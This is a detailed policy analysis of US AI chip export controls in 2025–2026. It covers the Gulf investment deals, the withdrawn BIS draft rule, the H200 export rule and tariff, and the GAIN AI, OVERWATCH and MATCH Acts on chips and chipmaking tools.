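BIS had considered extending the bargain well beyond the Gulf. On February 26, 2026, a government website listed a draft rule as under review by other agencies. The rule was called "AI Action Plan Implementation", after the White House plan of July 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), the draft would have required American permission for nearly all exports of AI chips. Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a document with conditions that grew stricter with the size of the installation. The last column uses TrendForce's power estimate for GB300s.

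| Size of installation | Possible conditions | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | A license, unless the seller monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from forming a cluster | Under 2 megawatts |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to Washington | Up to 194 megawatts |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export control officials as well | Up to 389 megawatts |
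| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in US AI data centers, or security guarantees | 389 megawatts and above |

The investment condition would have applied only to very large projects. It was also one of two options, and Reuters reported no required amount. The requirements for smaller purchases would have affected far more buyers. Under the diffusion rule, a company from Britain or Japan could have bought any number of chips without a license, but under this draft it might have needed its government's help to buy 50,000.

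The Commerce Department confirmed on March 5 that it was discussing new rules. It said they would not resemble Biden's, and that officials were considering how to formalize the approach they had taken with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

On March 13 the department withdrew the draft without giving a reason on the government website. Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* quoted an official who said the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine AI leadership with national security. People familiar with the draft told Freifeld, also of Reuters, that it seemed quite burdensome. The department had made the same complaint about Biden's rule. None of these accounts attributes the withdrawal to objections from allied governments.

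Three days later, Commerce invited proposals for the export packages that Trump had ordered in July 2025, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The government was again offering to help foreigners buy American AI, just after it had considered requiring them to invest in American data centers in return for chips.

### What matching would cost a buyer

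Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* said the draft would have made large clusters effectively twice as expensive for foreign buyers. That estimate is the article's own, and it assumes BIS would have copied the terms reported for the Gulf licenses, under which buyers invest one dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spend at home.

Suppose a company plans a $10 billion data center in its own country. It needs $20 billion in total if it must match the full amount, or $15 billion to $16 billion if it must match only the chips, which make up 50 to 60 percent of the cost. So the estimate of the cash needed is right if the company must match the full amount.

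But the second $10 billion is an investment, and the company owns something in return for it. What it loses each year is:

annual cost = amount matched × (return available elsewhere − return on the American investment)

If the American data center earns 6 percent a year and the company could have earned 8 percent elsewhere, matching $10 billion costs it $200 million a year. Over five years that comes to $1 billion, or a tenth of the price of its own data center. Matching costs nothing if American data centers are the better investment, but it could cost much more than $1 billion if the AI market falls and the American stake loses its value.

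Investors' ability to raise the money may matter more than the return. A sovereign wealth fund looking for places to invest can easily make a matching investment, but a Malaysian developer that has already borrowed heavily for one data center probably can't borrow for a second one in Texas. Matching favors rich states over ordinary companies. It also costs least for investors who wanted to put money into American data centers anyway, and Washington would get the least additional building from them.

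### Does Gulf money add to the buildout?

Supporters of the Gulf deals say they bring capital to the United States. The sums are large even for AI. Spread evenly over ten years, $1.4 trillion is $140 billion a year, about a fifth of what Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the biggest American technology companies to spend on clusters in 2026. But only part of it would go to data centers. Those were delayed more by shortages of gas turbines and of chip packaging at TSMC, which Emirati investors can't fix, than by a lack of money.

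The shortage of electricity is a stronger argument for the deals. If American companies have chips that they cannot power at home, installing them in Abu Dhabi adds to the computing power those companies can use. If chips are scarcer than power, each one sent to the Gulf is missing from a cluster in the United States, and the matching investment can't replace it. Chips and power were both in short supply in 2026, so the effect probably differed between companies.

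It also matters whether compute in Abu Dhabi counts as American. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the advanced chips there. That is probably American enough for serving customers in India or East Africa, but it is less reassuring for training a frontier model in a crisis, because the land, the power supply and the police are Emirati.

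### Keeping Huawei out

Supporters of the deals also argue, as critics of the diffusion rule did, that restricting chip sales would push buyers toward China. Sacks said Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", while Biden's had driven countries toward China. The American Security Project argues that broad controls gave up influence over the region's AI industry to China, and that Chinese systems there could be used for surveillance.

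There was little evidence for this in 2025. Huawei offered Emirati customers a few thousand of its older 910B chips, along with remote access to better ones in China, but had made little progress by July. Some Trump officials saw the small offer as proof that Huawei could not compete. G42, the most important Emirati buyer, had removed its Huawei equipment during the Biden administration, when chips were hard to get. That suggests scarcity gave Washington more influence over G42, at least while China had little to sell.

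The argument may grow stronger as Huawei's production improves. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* calls the policy a gamble that revenue and innovation from competing with China in the Gulf will outweigh the added risk of technology reaching adversaries. It does not judge which approach is right, and the few chips delivered since then have not settled the question.

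### Frontier clusters under another government

Critics worry most about where the clusters will be. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025), Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned the United States against depending on the region for AI as it once had for oil. Aschenbrenner had given a similar warning a year earlier. *Silicon Sandstorms*, from the British defense institute RUSI, adds that Gulf monarchies could use advanced AI for surveillance, repression or military purposes.

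The size of the campus gives these warnings some force. Its first gigawatt alone would match the largest training cluster that Aschenbrenner's trend line projects for 2026. Commerce described the campus as serving customers in the region, which is less sensitive than training new models, but the same chips can do both. A site designed for chatbots could later be used to train a frontier model or store its weights.

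War with Iran has made the Gulf look riskier. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect companies to be slow to invest in the region while the war continues. Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, reports that Nvidia said in October its plans there had not changed. The war helped the Emirates' case in Washington, and BIS cited Emirati help against Iran as a reason for the July rule.

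Leber and colleagues are most critical of that rule. They say it let G42 buy millions of chips without the security conditions on earlier shipments. It also ended limits on Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centers, because BIS had written those limits into the licenses. The November 2026 rule on rented chips may have restored some of this control. They found no new Emirati security commitments in return and no visible concessions on China or Russia, only the reported promise that G42 would become mostly American-owned.

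Critics also note that people close to Trump have benefited from Emirati connections. MGX used a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family to make a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story. Senator Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. These ties make it harder for the administration to show that it chose its terms for strategic reasons, especially when it asked for so little, though they don't prove that anyone bought the change.

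### Allies as a source of money

The February draft raised a different objection, because it would have applied to countries that nobody suspected of helping China. Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at IFP, told Alper and Nellis that the draft could help keep chips from China and make the largest clusters more secure. But he thought its license requirements were too broad, and that applying them worldwide suggested the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security.

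The choice offered to the largest buyers supports Khan's suspicion. Investing in American data centers does nothing to reduce any security risk from 200,000 chips in another country, and if those chips pose no risk, it is hard to see why security law should block the sale. The diffusion rule offended allies by ranking them, but countries in its top group got their chips without being asked to invest in the United States.

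Gulf governments have objected much less. They have money to invest and had needed licenses since 2023, so the bargain improved their position. In his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the Emirati ambassador in Washington described investment in American data centers as part of a long-term strategy. The Emirates is still keeping other options open. Leber and colleagues point out that MGX recently increased its investment in a Paris data center built around Mistral, the French AI company.

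American policy could also change again. In November 2026, after the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, leading members of both parties in Congress pressed for new chip controls in the annual defense bill. Winter-Levy told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts but announce fewer new ones.

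## American buyers first: the H200 rule and the GAIN AI Act

Selling chips to China leaves fewer for American clusters only if chips are scarce. If they are, as IFP argues, refusing the sale both adds to American supply and keeps compute from China.

Two measures drew on this argument. The GAIN AI Act, a Senate bill, would have let American buyers claim chips before exporters could sell them to China. Congress dropped it in December 2025. A month later, BIS made H200 sales to China possible, provided exporters certify that no American customer will wait longer as a result.

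### What limited supply in 2026

The number of chips Nvidia can sell depends on whichever is scarcest: TSMC's most advanced production lines, HBM or advanced packaging.

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that capacity for AI chips was very tight. Cloud companies had told him that the supply of TSMC's chips limited them more than the supply of electricity did. TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, mostly on new capacity, but a chip factory takes two or three years to build, so most of that spending could not raise output in 2026.

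Memory supply was at least as tight. SK Hynix said in October 2025, and Micron in December, that they had already sold all the HBM they would make in 2026. Memory companies can switch production from ordinary memory to HBM, but a gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much silicon wafer, so switching makes ordinary memory scarce too.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in 2023 and 2024. TSMC has been adding packaging lines, which it can build faster than chip factories. As a result, packaging was probably less of a constraint in 2026 than memory or processors, though it was still in short supply.

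Nvidia's orders suggest the market stayed tight. Its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. Nvidia would have little reason to commit so much money in advance if it expected to find spare capacity. But suppliers also expand in response to such commitments, so supply is fixed only for months or a couple of years.

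### The H20 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023. Its TPP is 2,368, less than a sixth of the H100's, but its memory is faster, which makes it good at running finished models. According to *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, the Trump administration blocked H20 exports in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in December approved exports of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, opposes the sales.

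The April decision shows that a late refusal can do little for American buyers. Nvidia had already made or ordered large numbers of H20s, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for those it could no longer sell. It had expected to lose $5.5 billion but reused some of the materials. It later sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China. Most of the rest was a loss to Nvidia that added nothing to American clusters, because few buyers with access to better chips wanted one designed to satisfy export rules.

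The H200 is a standard product that American companies have been buying since 2024, so a chip refused to China has other possible customers.

### What BIS required for American customers

The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That includes the H200 and its AMD equivalent, the MI325X, but not Nvidia's Blackwell chips. To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, an exporter has to meet these conditions:

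- The chip was on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- There is enough supply in the United States that the Chinese sale will not delay any American order, existing or new, for any of the exporter's advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times".
- Making the chips for China will not divert foundry capacity from chips of a similar or more advanced generation for American users.
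- China and Macau together receive no more than half as much of the product, measured in TPP, as the exporter has shipped to American customers.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment in the United States.
- The buyer is not a military user, will not give military users remote access, and has adequate security. The exporter must also list any remote users from China and several other countries.

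BIS defines "American" buyers as customers in the United States who will use the chips there. The rule doesn't protect an order from a Japanese cloud company or a Microsoft order for a data center in Malaysia. IFP had worried about supplies for allies too, but a sale to China can delay an ally's order without breaking any of the rule's conditions.

The cap is weaker than it looks because BIS counts American shipments from the day the product first went on sale:

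H200s exported to China and Macau ≤ ½ × H200s shipped to American customers since launch

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers since 2024, it could send 500,000 to China in one quarter, even if it sold none in the United States that quarter. The cap limits China's share of the H200's lifetime sales, whether or not chips are scarce at the time.

The condition on delays comes closer to measuring scarcity, but if every customer waits a year for chips, a year becomes the normal lead time, and an order that takes a year is not late. The condition on foundry capacity doesn't mention HBM, so an exporter could use scarce memory for Chinese orders as long as no American order fell behind schedule. Exporters certify all this themselves and supply supporting data. BIS says it will routinely check the relevant parts, but other buyers can't see whether a Chinese order was filled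 ahead of theirs.

### The 25 percent charge

When President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, he said the government would take 25 percent. He had made a similar deal that August, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and its AMD counterpart to China. The legal basis for that deal was doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging fees for license applications.

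For the H200, Trump instead imposed a 25 percent import tariff on January 14, 2026, which covers chips in a narrow performance range that includes the H200 and the MI325X. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China would not normally pass through the United States. But BIS offered case-by-case review only for exports from the United States and required the laboratory tests to take place there. The chips therefore have to enter the country, where the importer pays the tariff, before they can go on to China.

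Trump exempted chips for American data centers from the tariff, along with those for startups, research, repairs and government use. The tariff on an H200 sold to China would be up to $6,750 at the price of about $27,000 that Reuters reported for Chinese orders. Nvidia would have to charge a Chinese buyer $33,750 to keep as much as it would from an American paying $27,000.

The tariff therefore gives Nvidia a reason to serve Americans first when American and Chinese buyers want the same chip. It also gives the Treasury a financial stake in approving sales to China. BIS had approved 879,000 chips for China by the end of May 2026, and the tariff could bring in almost $6 billion if they all shipped.

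### The GAIN AI Act

GAIN stands for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wanted the act to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. An exporter applying to sell advanced chips to China or another arms-embargoed country would have had to certify that Americans had the first chance to buy them. It would also have had to show that it had no backlog of American orders, that the sale would not create one, and that the foreign buyer was not getting better terms.

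BIS's later rule has much in common with the GAIN AI Act, including the condition on delays. The main difference is that the Act would have given American buyers a right of first refusal, so Nvidia would have had to offer H200s to an American startup that wanted them before seeking permission to sell them to Tencent. Under BIS's rule, the startup depends on Nvidia to report honestly that it can fill the order. Congress would have had to vote to remove the Act's protection, whereas BIS can rewrite its rule on its own. Neither measure directly benefits allied buyers.

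The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of its annual defense bill. Anthropic supported it, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft did too. All three buy large amounts of compute and stood to benefit from being served before foreign customers.

Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve others, so the bill would solve a problem that did not exist. It also said the bill would restrict competition worldwide. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, called the bill even worse for the United States than the diffusion rule. The White House also lobbied against it. In early December, congressional leaders left the bill out of the final defense bill, and Trump approved the H200 sales a few days later.

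#### The 2026 defense bill

Banks took a different approach in 2026 with his AI OVERWATCH Act, which he got into the Senate's new defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the bill's provisions on China, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

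On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott became the last lawmaker to agree to include OVERWATCH and two other export bills in the final defense package. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that OVERWATCH would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet voted on the package.

Feith describes OVERWATCH as a way to put limits on the most capable chips into law, require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving sensitive licenses, and speed up exports to allies. Neither the GAIN AI Act nor the H200 rule offered allies faster approvals. OVERWATCH would restrict chips mainly by how powerful they are, whereas the GAIN AI Act's main test was whether an American buyer was waiting for them. A ban on Blackwells would therefore hold even if American demand collapsed and Nvidia had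 a large unsold stock. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, and BIS could apparently keep approving exports of it case by case.

### How many H200s China received

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that exporters had requested licenses for 3.4 million AI chips for China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals, made from December 2025 through May 2026, covered Nvidia and AMD chips. If BIS applied its cap to all of them, the two companies must have shipped at least twice as many chips of the same types, or 1.76 million, to American customers. Approving every request would have required shipping 6.8 million to American customers, so the cap alone may have ruled out many of the remaining requests.

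The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Alibaba and its subsidiaries had asked for about 949,000, according to Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026). All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review. The department responded that its January rule had added significant security requirements.

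Few chips had gone to China, although McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China". EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the committee's records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". Feith says China had received no H200s as of April. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

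In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, though the United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Reuters reported that several other large Chinese companies had since obtained about 10,000 each. If five companies received that many, the total would be 50,000, less than 6 percent of what BIS had approved. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China.

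#### Why Beijing held them back

Most of the restraint came from Beijing. Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep the H200s outside the mainland so domestic chipmakers would have customers on the mainland. Under BIS's rule, however, a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. Hong Kong suits both governments, because BIS has treated it as part of China since 2020 and it lies outside the mainland's customs border. But Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong and that the city couldn't power them.

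Feith suggests other possible reasons for China's reluctance. Its companies may have been hoping for permission to buy Blackwells, or they may already have been getting better chips through smuggling, purchases abroad and rented compute.

### When a refusal frees a chip

Nvidia says that licensed H200 sales to China will not affect its ability to supply customers in the United States. That could have been true of the first shipments. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock and that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million for 2026. Selling chips already in stock doesn't use memory or foundry capacity needed to make Blackwells. It deprives American buyers only if they want H200s at that price and have data centers that can power them.

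TSMC would have had to make the other 1.3 million. An H200 has one large piece of processor silicon and 141 gigabytes of HBM. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, has two pieces of about that size and 288 gigabytes. Both chips use TSMC's 4-nanometer technology and the same generation of HBM. The materials for two H200s are therefore roughly enough for one B300, which by CSIS's conversion has nearly four times the TPP of a single H200. American buyers would get almost twice as much computing power from B300s as China would have from H200s made with the same materials.

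Feith cites an IFP estimate that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026. Making B300s instead of all 879,000 approved chips would add about 440,000, or 6 percent. This estimate is generous because it treats every approved chip as a newly made H200. The same calculation for the roughly 50,000 chips that may have arrived gives less than half a percent.

The effect on China would be much larger. Measured by TPP, 879,000 H200s equal about 230,000 B300s, more than the 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents that IFP expects from Huawei in all of 2026. Refusing to export H200s therefore raises the compute ratio mainly by keeping compute from China. The extra chips for American clusters are a fairly small added benefit at the volumes BIS has approved.

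The timing of a refusal matters as much as the number of chips refused. If the refusal comes before Nvidia places its orders, Nvidia can book the same wafers and memory for Blackwells. Once the H200s are in production, it can only look for another buyer. If Nvidia expects China to remain closed for years, it may also order less new capacity from its suppliers, and some of the refused chips will then never be made. This effect was probably small in 2026, given how fast Nvidia's commitments grew without Chinese orders.

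Shifting production from H200s to Nvidia's newest chips is also getting harder. By November Nvidia was shipping its next generation, Vera Rubin, which uses TSMC's 3-nanometer technology and a newer type of HBM. TSMC and the memory companies can still use capacity freed from H200s to make more Blackwells, but they need time to convert it for Rubin.

Nvidia may also sell a freed chip to a Gulf or European buyer instead of an American one, especially if American data centers are waiting for electricity. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers the first chance to buy it, but a company without the electricity for another cluster would have had little reason to accept.

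### Does Nvidia need the money?

Nvidia also argues that foreign sales pay for research that keeps American chips ahead. This argument and IFP's argument about scarcity can't both be largely true. If every chip has another buyer, Nvidia loses little or no revenue by refusing China. It loses more only on chips that nobody else wants, and selling those to China takes nothing from an American cluster.

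In 2026 Nvidia had plenty of buyers and money. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October, twice as much as a year earlier. That quarter it spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, which include all its research, and returned three times as much, $28.1 billion, to shareholders. At $27,000 each, all 879,000 approved chips would have brought in about $24 billion before the tariff, a fifth of that quarter's revenue. Losing those chip sales might disappoint shareholders, but it would not force Nvidia to cut research.

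Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported in August that Nvidia forecast no data center revenue from China even after the first H200s shipped. In November, Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, again assuming no revenue from AI chips in China.

The argument is stronger over a longer period. The full 3.4 million chips would have been worth about $92 billion, and a slump in American demand could make Nvidia need those sales. Huang also used to argue that Chinese developers who learn to work with Nvidia's software will keep buying American chips, while those cut off from it will improve Huawei's software. Feith replies that a large share of the Chinese chip market is the wrong goal, because the chips would help Chinese companies train better models and build cloud services that compete with American ones in other countries.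 Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it turned away most of the H200s that Washington had approved, which has also made Huang's plan hard to test.

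## Chipmaking tools and the allies who make them

Refusing to sell China H200s has a large effect because Huawei makes so few AI chips. By IFP's estimates for 2026, blocking the sale of all 879,000 approved chips would have cut the combined compute from those chips and Huawei's by 59 to 79 percent. If Huawei made ten times as many chips as IFP's highest estimate, blocking the same sales would cut the total by only 13 percent.

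Denying China chips works for long only if China also lacks the machines to make good chips in large numbers. American firms sell many of those machines, but the best lithography machines are Dutch, and Japanese firms compete with American ones at most other steps of chipmaking. Feith told senators that chipmaking tools may be the most important export-control issue.

### Which machines matter

The finest lines a lithography machine can print in one exposure depend on its light and its optics:

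line width ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k, about 0.3 in a well-run factory, stands for the rest of the process. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometers and a film of water under the lens, which raises the aperture to 1.35. They can print lines about 43 nanometers wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers with an aperture of 0.33, and they get down to about 12. (The "7-nanometer" in the name of a manufacturing process is a label, not the width of anything on the chip.)

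A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by printing one layer in several passes, a method called multiple patterning. SMIC makes its 7-nanometer chips this way. Every pass has to line up with the one before, and the extra passes slow production. ASML's best immersion machine handles 330 wafers an hour, so a layer that takes four exposures can be printed on only about 82 wafers an hour.

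Each extra pass also needs more etching, which removes material from the wafer, and more deposition, which adds thin films to it. A country cut off from EUV therefore needs more etching and deposition tools to make the same chip. Making HBM also requires these tools, because memory makers etch deep holes through each chip and fill them with metal before bonding the chips into a stack.

| Tool | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese firms' share of purchases in China, 2025 |
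|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | 18% |
| Etching | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Over 40% |
| Deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) | Over 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | KLA (US) | 25% |

The shares come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Most of the Chinese lithography machines in that 18 percent are for older types of chip or for packaging.

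### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to in 2023

The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, when it held back an export license under American pressure. BIS's October 2022 controls stopped American firms from selling many other tools to advanced Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese competitors could still sell theirs. In January 2023 the three governments agreed to close that gap.

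Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment that July, including tools for etching, deposition and cleaning. Its rule did not name China. The Dutch controls followed in September and covered ASML's better immersion machines and some deposition tools. The Netherlands later took over licensing of two older immersion models from the United States and added some measuring equipment to its own controls. Because both countries had their own controls, BIS exempted them when it extended its foreign direct product rule to more foreign tools in December 2024.

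Neither country agreed to stop selling older immersion machines to China as a whole. According to TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, no Chinese buyer can get the most advanced immersion machines, but only certain named companies are barred from buying the less advanced ones. A factory that isn't on a list can buy them, and so can a front company. "DUV" is also a broad category. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* points out that it runs from a 1988 Nikon machine to a 2022 ASML model, so where to draw the line depends on whether the aim is to stop 14-nanometer, 7-nanometer or 5-nanometer chips.

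American officials also pressed both allies in 2024 to restrict servicing. ASML can still do basic maintenance on machines in China, but not upgrades that would significantly improve them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. The machines need regular maintenance, which may be worth more to SMIC than another new scanner.

Parts are another gap in the export controls. China's first domestic immersion machines contain many critical components from Japan, and Tom's Hardware reports that late deliveries of these parts limited production in 2026. Feith adds that American toolmakers sell to China from plants abroad, so U.S. controls have loopholes too.

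China used the time to buy equipment, and its chipmakers spent a record $49.5 billion on it in 2024. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, China made its much-publicized 7-nanometer chips on DUV machines it had stockpiled from ASML before the restrictions took effect. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) puts the number of DUV machines used for China's advanced chipmaking at just 343.

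### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 Republicans and Democrats in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to make the allies' controls as strict as America's. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* records one sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts, complaining that American restrictions on tools were stronger than those of close allies and that Beijing used front companies to get around lists of named companies.

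As introduced, the bill would:

- ban exports of immersion DUV machines to all of China;
- write restrictions on five Chinese companies into law: SMIC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC;
- ban servicing of restricted machines already in China;
- give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls.

If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's tools through the foreign direct product rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The United States could plausibly enforce this against ASML, whose EUV light sources come from its San Diego subsidiary.

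The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on April 22 (AIP (2026), in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*). In July the Senate moved to add it to the annual defense bill along with two measures on chips, and Beijing called the package a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). According to Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, the bill still looked unlikely to pass until November, when reports about chip smuggling and Jensen Huang discredited the leading opponent of tighter controls.

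On December 3, Tim Scott cleared MATCH for the defense bill along with OVERWATCH. By then negotiators had softened the part on servicing. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines, but Faisal reports that it would no longer face an outright ban. On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the bill too broad and thought it might be delayed until the next year if Congress couldn't amend it in time.

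#### How the allies have responded

The Dutch government has rejected the bill. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the December G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*), and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, arranged two days of talks in Washington. Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner who had protested against the diffusion rule, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

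The Dutch already restrict most of what matters for the newest chips, so part of their objection is about who decides. The rest is about money, with roughly €9 billion at stake. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue, which it forecasts at €43 billion to €45 billion. China's share of ASML's machine sales has halved from 41 percent in 2024, but because the company has grown, the value of its Chinese sales has probably fallen by only about a quarter.

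Most of the reported opposition is Dutch, though the Japanese companies Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same rules. Japan also has reason to be cautious, because in 2024, when Washington was asking for tighter controls, Chinese officials reportedly warned that they could cut Japan off from minerals its carmakers need.

In autumn 2025 the Netherlands took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker with its headquarters there. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which left European carmakers short of basic chips. Reiners expects that Beijing would readily make an example of the Dutch again if ASML stopped servicing machines in China. He also argues that European governments don't share Washington's interest in holding back Chinese AI, because Chinese models give them an alternative to closed American ones.

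MATCH's supporters fairly complain that when a Japanese firm makes a sale that an American firm gave up, the United States loses revenue and China still gets the tool. But a 150-day deadline backed by a threat may not produce willing partners, and export controls depend on local officials to investigate and enforce them. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June put more weight on diplomacy, calling for a report to Congress within 120 days on talks with supplier countries.

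ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that the bill would make tool controls almost impossible to change, because a president could no longer relax them alone. Reiners thinks the White House would still have discretion over how strictly to apply them. The bill's softer text on servicing supports Reiners, since an administration that wants good relations with Beijing could approve every request. Chiu argues that American rules already allow a response to servicing, which would make the obstacle more political than legal.

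### How many chips China can make

SMIC doesn't publish its output of advanced chips, so every estimate is indirect. IFP converts Huawei's expected 2026 production into B300 equivalents and estimates it at about 1 to 2 percent of what American companies will produce. The top of the range is more than twice the bottom. Outsiders don't know how many of SMIC's processors work or how much foreign memory Huawei has left in storage, and either could account for much of the gap.

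Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, Bloomberg cited people familiar with Huawei's plans in reporting that the company aimed to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. A 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,000, so 600,000 of them would equal about 120,000 B300s, well within IFP's range. This is somewhat reassuring, but it compares a plan with a forecast, and neither is a count of finished chips.

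Feith cites a comparison of published specifications and product plans in which Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, a gap that could widen to 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which went on sale in 2026, still falls short of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. But the 2027 forecast dates from late 2025, and Huawei has since brought the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company also admitted it can't meet demand.

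TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* reports that Huawei takes 43 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and its rival Cambricon 11 percent, with 15 Chinese AI chip companies competing for space on the same production lines. Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 percent of the domestic market (Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). Because Nvidia has all but left that market, Chinese chipmakers could reach that share even while the market is badly short of chips.

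Memory may be the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT might make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Huawei 910C chips. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 CXMT was having a record year in ordinary memory, but no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. Huawei sells chips with own-brand HBM and has not named the manufacturer.

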